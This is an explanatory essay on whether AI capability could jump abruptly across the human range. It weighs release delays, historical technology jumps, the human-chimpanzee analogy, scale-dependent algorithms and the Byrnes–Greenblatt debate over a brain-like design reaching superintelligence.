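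High prices may not last long. Willison (2026) reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra matched the earlier Claude Fable 5 on programming tasks at less than half the cost per task.

Developers can also train a model to do quickly what it once did slowly. AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its developers repeatedly trained the network to predict what the slower combination would choose, then used the improved network to guide the next search. After 40 days, the network without any search had an Elo rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional, and the combination had a rating of 5,185. Forethought thinks a similar process might work for language models, though the gains could soon stop. If it works, a company could take an ability from needing a lot of compute to needing little before anyone outside has used the slow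 version. Long reasoning would then no longer soften the jump.

### Progress behind closed doors

A constant delay in releasing models, like a constant lag in adoption, only shifts the curve later. A jump appears when the delay changes. At 1.2 OOMs a year, a company that released nothing for ten months and then released its newest model would give customers a whole OOM at once.

Forethought describes how a company could use its best models to train better ones instead of selling them. The EU's AI Act would not require oversight until the company put a model on the market. The public and politicians would have no experience of the models in between, so they would face less regulation and a more abrupt shock when the company released a new model.

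OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing it. Press reports from August 2026, collected on the page *GPT 6*, described Astra running experiments in OpenAI's own code and doing work that used to take a researcher a week. At that point, its release still depended on new safeguards. In early September, Willison reported that Artificial Analysis had given Astra 61 on a broad index of ability, the same score as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. People who followed that index saw no progress, even though people inside OpenAI had seen a model that could do a week of research. Outsiders may therefore not notice what has changed even after a model is released.

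Secrecy creates a large jump only if all the leading companies hold back together. When GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were within weeks of each other, neither company could have surprised the world much by hiding its model while the other sold one. But they might all hold back if, for example, each decided that its best model was too dangerous to release, or that its chips were worth more for research than for serving customers.

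### How rarely technologies have jumped

AI Impacts has also looked at how often other technologies have jumped. Chess programs made a bit over five years' worth of progress at once in 2007. By around 2018, AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, but it knew of several other likely cases and hadn't finished looking. It concluded that such jumps are rare, and that no argument it had seen made one much more likely for AI.

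To estimate the probability of a jump from these five cases, though, we would need to know how many technologies had the chance to jump. AI Impacts also left out measures that start from zero. The first roller coaster was an infinite improvement in the number of roller coasters, but that jump was unimportant. The first AI able to run a company might be a jump from zero that matters. AI Impacts answers that an important invention should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. It found no clear tendency for technologies that later became important to start with a jump.

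AI Impacts listed evidence that would change its mind, and some of it has since appeared. One item was quantitative models in which AI's help with AI research leads to very fast growth. Davidson and the AI Futures Project have built such models, but the models rest heavily on guesses, and AI Impacts points out that such growth would not strictly be a jump, since each step is only a little faster than the last. Another item was a substantial jump in recent AI progress, on a measure people had been trying to improve. The arrival of reasoning models doesn't qualify, because the gain equalled only about nine months of earlier progress.

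The historical record is therefore good evidence against AI leaping ten years ahead of its trend, which at 1.2 OOMs a year would take 12 OOMs of effective compute in one step. But the record is a poor guide to whether AI will cross a narrow window in one release. If going from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them takes only one OOM of effective compute, a single release could cross that window, and AI Impacts' method would count it as a jump of ten months.

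## Could a new design carry AI across the window in one step?

The calculations so far count each better algorithm as a small gain in effective compute. But if researchers found a single design worth four OOMs, AI could cross Davidson's whole window even if the supply of chips didn't grow. People who think this could happen often point to human evolution, in which a fairly small biological change brought new abilities in almost every field.

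### Humans and chimpanzees

Human brains are only three to four times as big as chimpanzees', and the two species separated just a few million years ago. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment.

Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. The same brains later proved capable of chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. Natural selection can't have added many genes in so short a time, so Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can open up many fields at once. AI researchers might come across a similar change and could then run the new design on 100 times as many chips.

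If the difference between chimpanzees and humans were mostly brain size, ordinary growth in compute might be enough. A factor of three to four is about half an OOM, which takes five or six months at Greenblatt's pace, or up to a year if a bigger model also needs proportionally more data. But developers have already made much larger increases, such as the 300-fold step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, without a comparable leap.

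Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution selected for surviving offspring, not usefulness, and a trait that isn't being selected for can change very suddenly. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should find weak but useful forms of general intelligence early. One defender of this argument offers the analogy of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and improves suddenly, because years of physics have prepared them for it. Someone who had studied algebra from the start would have improved steadily.

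Yudkowsky answers that this argument only explains why AI might differ from evolution and gives no positive reason to expect smooth progress. The small change with the huge effect exists whether or not evolution was selecting for it. An AI that became general might also start with advantages that early humans lacked, such as fast arithmetic and fluent programming.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy with human evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die. Human culture let knowledge build up across generations, and on Pope's account, ending that enormous loss produced the human leap. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so he sees no similar leap for them to make.

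### Could developers overlook something as evolution did?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Ngo gave the first claim a probability of 50% and the second 30%. If the two are independent, there is only a 15% chance that both are true. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because many other considerations matter.

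Chimpanzees may have lacked culture because it wasn't yet worth having. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts about ten transfers on average. At 95%, it lasts about 20. This small improvement in copying doubles how long the skill survives, and AI developers might see a similarly steep rise in usefulness. Ngo thought this explanation about as likely as Christiano's, at 40% to 45%. A critic pointed out that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so the number of skills that survive could still rise gradually. As with the compute window, how abrupt the rise is depends on how closely the thresholds are spaced.

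People can also overlook good ideas for years. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Meanwhile, computers kept getting faster. If a new idea works by making better use of compute, finding it late produces a bigger jump than finding it early.

### A late discovery can be worth more

Effective compute normally represents an algorithm's benefit as a fixed multiplier on compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with a line that shows how ability rises with training compute. A better algorithm moves the whole line to the left, so that every level of ability takes, say, a third of the compute it did before. A single multiplier describes the benefit only if the new line is parallel to the old one. If the new line is steeper, the saving grows with the size of the training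 run.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a case of this. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced after 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute:

| Size of training run | Compute saved by the Transformer | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3 times | 0.8 |
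| 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26 times | 1.4 |
| Typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77 times | 1.9 |
| Typical of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 times | 2.5 |

If researchers had overlooked the Transformer until 2023, its discovery would have been worth about 2.5 OOMs at once. That is enough to cross a window of two OOMs, but not Davidson's window of four. The last two rows are uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models and the 2023 figure is an extrapolation across about five OOMs.

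Most of the other improvements they tested were small, and together saved less than a factor of ten. They conclude that algorithmic progress is "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between design changes.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly argues that an algorithm that reduces the compute needed by a factor of three today might reduce it by a factor of 100 if researchers find it later, when they have more compute. But the discovery probably can't be delayed very long, because more compute also makes a good algorithm easier to notice. With 2026 levels of compute, for example, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM.

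These changes in slope also make past trends a poor guide to the next design. Suppose a developer trains ever larger Transformers without improving the algorithm. The algorithm seems to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

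Effective compute can't measure a new design's advantage if the old design can't reach an ability at all, because no number of extra OOMs of compute would let the old design match the new one.

### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, however much developers improve them. He expects a different kind of AI to manage that, and to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

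Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure, and the instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome. Eight billion people have roughly the same design, and together they have learned everything from farming to rocketry. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. An AI built around it could learn any job much as a person does, so many skills would reach human level together for a reason unrelated to pretraining.

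Byrnes also guesses that such an AI would need a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be 2 × 10²² FLOP. The largest data centre of late 2025 could complete more than 20,000 such runs a month. Developers would already have far more chips than they needed, so freezing the world's supply would hardly slow the crossing. We also couldn't estimate how long the crossing would take by dividing the window by the growth rate of effective compute.

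The speed would depend on how much research remained. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. At the high end, a team of 30 might need a year. At the low end, a single training run could go all the way to superintelligence. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes's forecast doesn't require AI to improve itself, although that could shorten the time further.

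He expects so little work to remain because most of it comes earlier. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text. A brain-like AI would have to build up its understanding from scratch, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Such an AI would attract little attention until it could do things that language models can't. By then it would have nearly everything it needed, and developers could make it bigger, run it faster and copy it.

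Christiano's side could object that developers would make up for the design's weaknesses earlier by using larger models, running them faster and making more copies. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs something that keeps an already impressive AI below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that would be.

Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new design was 5 to 25 years away. He argued that a valuable idea can stay hidden, citing the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. Many proofs, he noted, look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He predicted that language models would help find the new design only as ordinary programming tools do. He was more worried about what would happen after the discovery, even if language models made it by themselves.

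### Greenblatt's case for a slower crossing

Greenblatt replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that he expects researchers to build weaker versions of any new design before the complete one. They could combine these versions with language models, so the new design might speed up existing trends without breaking them.

A design with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers took years to get from the basic idea to today's systems. He also thinks the brain looks considerably more complicated than a language model.

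Chess and Go programs took many years to cross the human range, and imitation and human rules of thumb got them fairly close to the best players. Greenblatt estimates that even at AlphaGo Zero's unusually steep rate of improvement, going from a skilled human to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times more compute (1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude). At the pace he usually assumes, that would take roughly 15 months to two years.

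Byrnes asks what would hold AI back, and Greenblatt's answer is inefficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. Improving its efficiency would take time, so Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

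Whether this would slow things down depends on how much computing the finished design needs:

| Compute for the finished design | Compute for a version 1,000 times less efficient | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² FLOP (Byrnes's guess) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About the same as GPT-4 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Cotra's estimate for 30 years of a human brain) | 10²⁷ FLOP | About twice the largest known run in July 2026 |

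If Byrnes's figure is right, many companies could afford even the inefficient version, so a shortage of chips wouldn't delay the design. If Cotra's is right, only the biggest developers could train it, and growth in compute would matter again.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt expects developers to train early versions on huge amounts of human text, which would make them useful sooner. Byrnes thinks that would hold a brain-like AI back. He argues that people say "huh?" when they hear something they don't understand, but a model trained to imitate would learn to repeat it. Greenblatt answers that people learn a great deal from each other, whatever we call the process, and that AI could use far more of this data than any person could.

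Byrnes compares today's language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that this comparison supports a more gradual change. Those programs already played quite well, so by analogy language models would automate a large share of human work before the new design arrived. The new design would then beat the best people over a year or two, using enormous computing resources.

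Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of progress, or about 400 times more effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. He gives only about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

### How quickly does a new design become efficient?

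Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that when people try to do something in machine learning, they soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. If so, a new design wouldn't spend years being 1,000 times less efficient than it could be.

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and a later correction to how developers balanced model size against data. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that this might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. He expects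 a brain-like AI to rely much less on training data, so the factor of 8 from better data wouldn't apply.

A commenter disputes this in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, which lists many later improvements. One of them, a training method called Muon, by itself roughly halves the compute needed. The commenter also gives an example in which newer training recipes cut the compute needed for one benchmark by more than a factor of ten, without training on a stronger model's output.

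Byrnes admits that language models are weak evidence about a completely different design. Their history also doesn't show that an efficient design quickly becomes useful. Even if the Transformer was close to its best form in 2018, getting to GPT-4 took another five years and far more compute and data. Byrnes's forecast also depends on the new design avoiding those delays.

### Would half a brain be useful?

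Another commenter argues that evolution gives a reason to expect early versions of a new design to be useful. Evolution makes small changes and keeps those that help, so each of the brain's innovations must have been useful when it appeared. If there were 20 of them, researchers who had found ten might have an AI that was extremely expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years. The commenter concedes that one of the 20 might account for most of the benefit.

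Copying a finished brain might not follow the same path, though. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he claims that until it is almost finished, it won't do anything impressive that language models can't. He also doubts that developers could get much by adding parts of the brain's design to language models. He thinks the cortex is what matters, and that developers already know about the other useful parts, such as learning from rewards.

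The clearest test would come once a design unlike language models begins to do valuable work that language models can't. Byrnes expects superintelligence after at most 30 more person-years of research from that point. If the design still fell short of human experts after hundreds of person-years, he would be wrong about the speed. Greenblatt expects a period of more than a year in which the design is useful but works only on large clusters, so the size of the training runs would also be evidence.

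Byrnes expects the new design to stay obscure until shortly before superintelligence, so the lack of a promising rival to language models isn't evidence against his view. But he would be wrong if language models automated all of AI research themselves. Greenblatt puts the chance of that at about 65%, if human-level AI arrives before 2035.

### Were reasoning models a step or a bend?

Reasoning models are the largest recent change of method. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that the ordinary model GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match its reasoning counterpart, o1, on mathematics and science tests. Estimates for different models and tests ranged from one to 100 times. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute OpenAI used.

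A gain of one OOM would cover a quarter of Davidson's window at once, but the gain from reasoning models was uneven. They improved greatly at some skills, but about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and the models gained little at creative writing or at guessing where someone took a photograph. For one of Anthropic's models, about half of the gain seemed to come from thinking for longer on each question.

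On broad measures of ability, Epoch AI found a modest step followed by faster improvement. Reasoning models may not explain all of the faster improvement. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the speedup in METR's time horizons to February or March 2024, about six months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and several non-reasoning models were already on the faster trend.

This looks more like Greenblatt's account than Byrnes's. OpenAI started from an existing model, released a weaker version and then improved it over several releases. But Byrnes counts reasoning models as language models, so he wouldn't expect them to cross the window in one step. Reasoning models are evidence about new methods developers can add to existing models, while his forecast concerns a design that has to be built from scratch.
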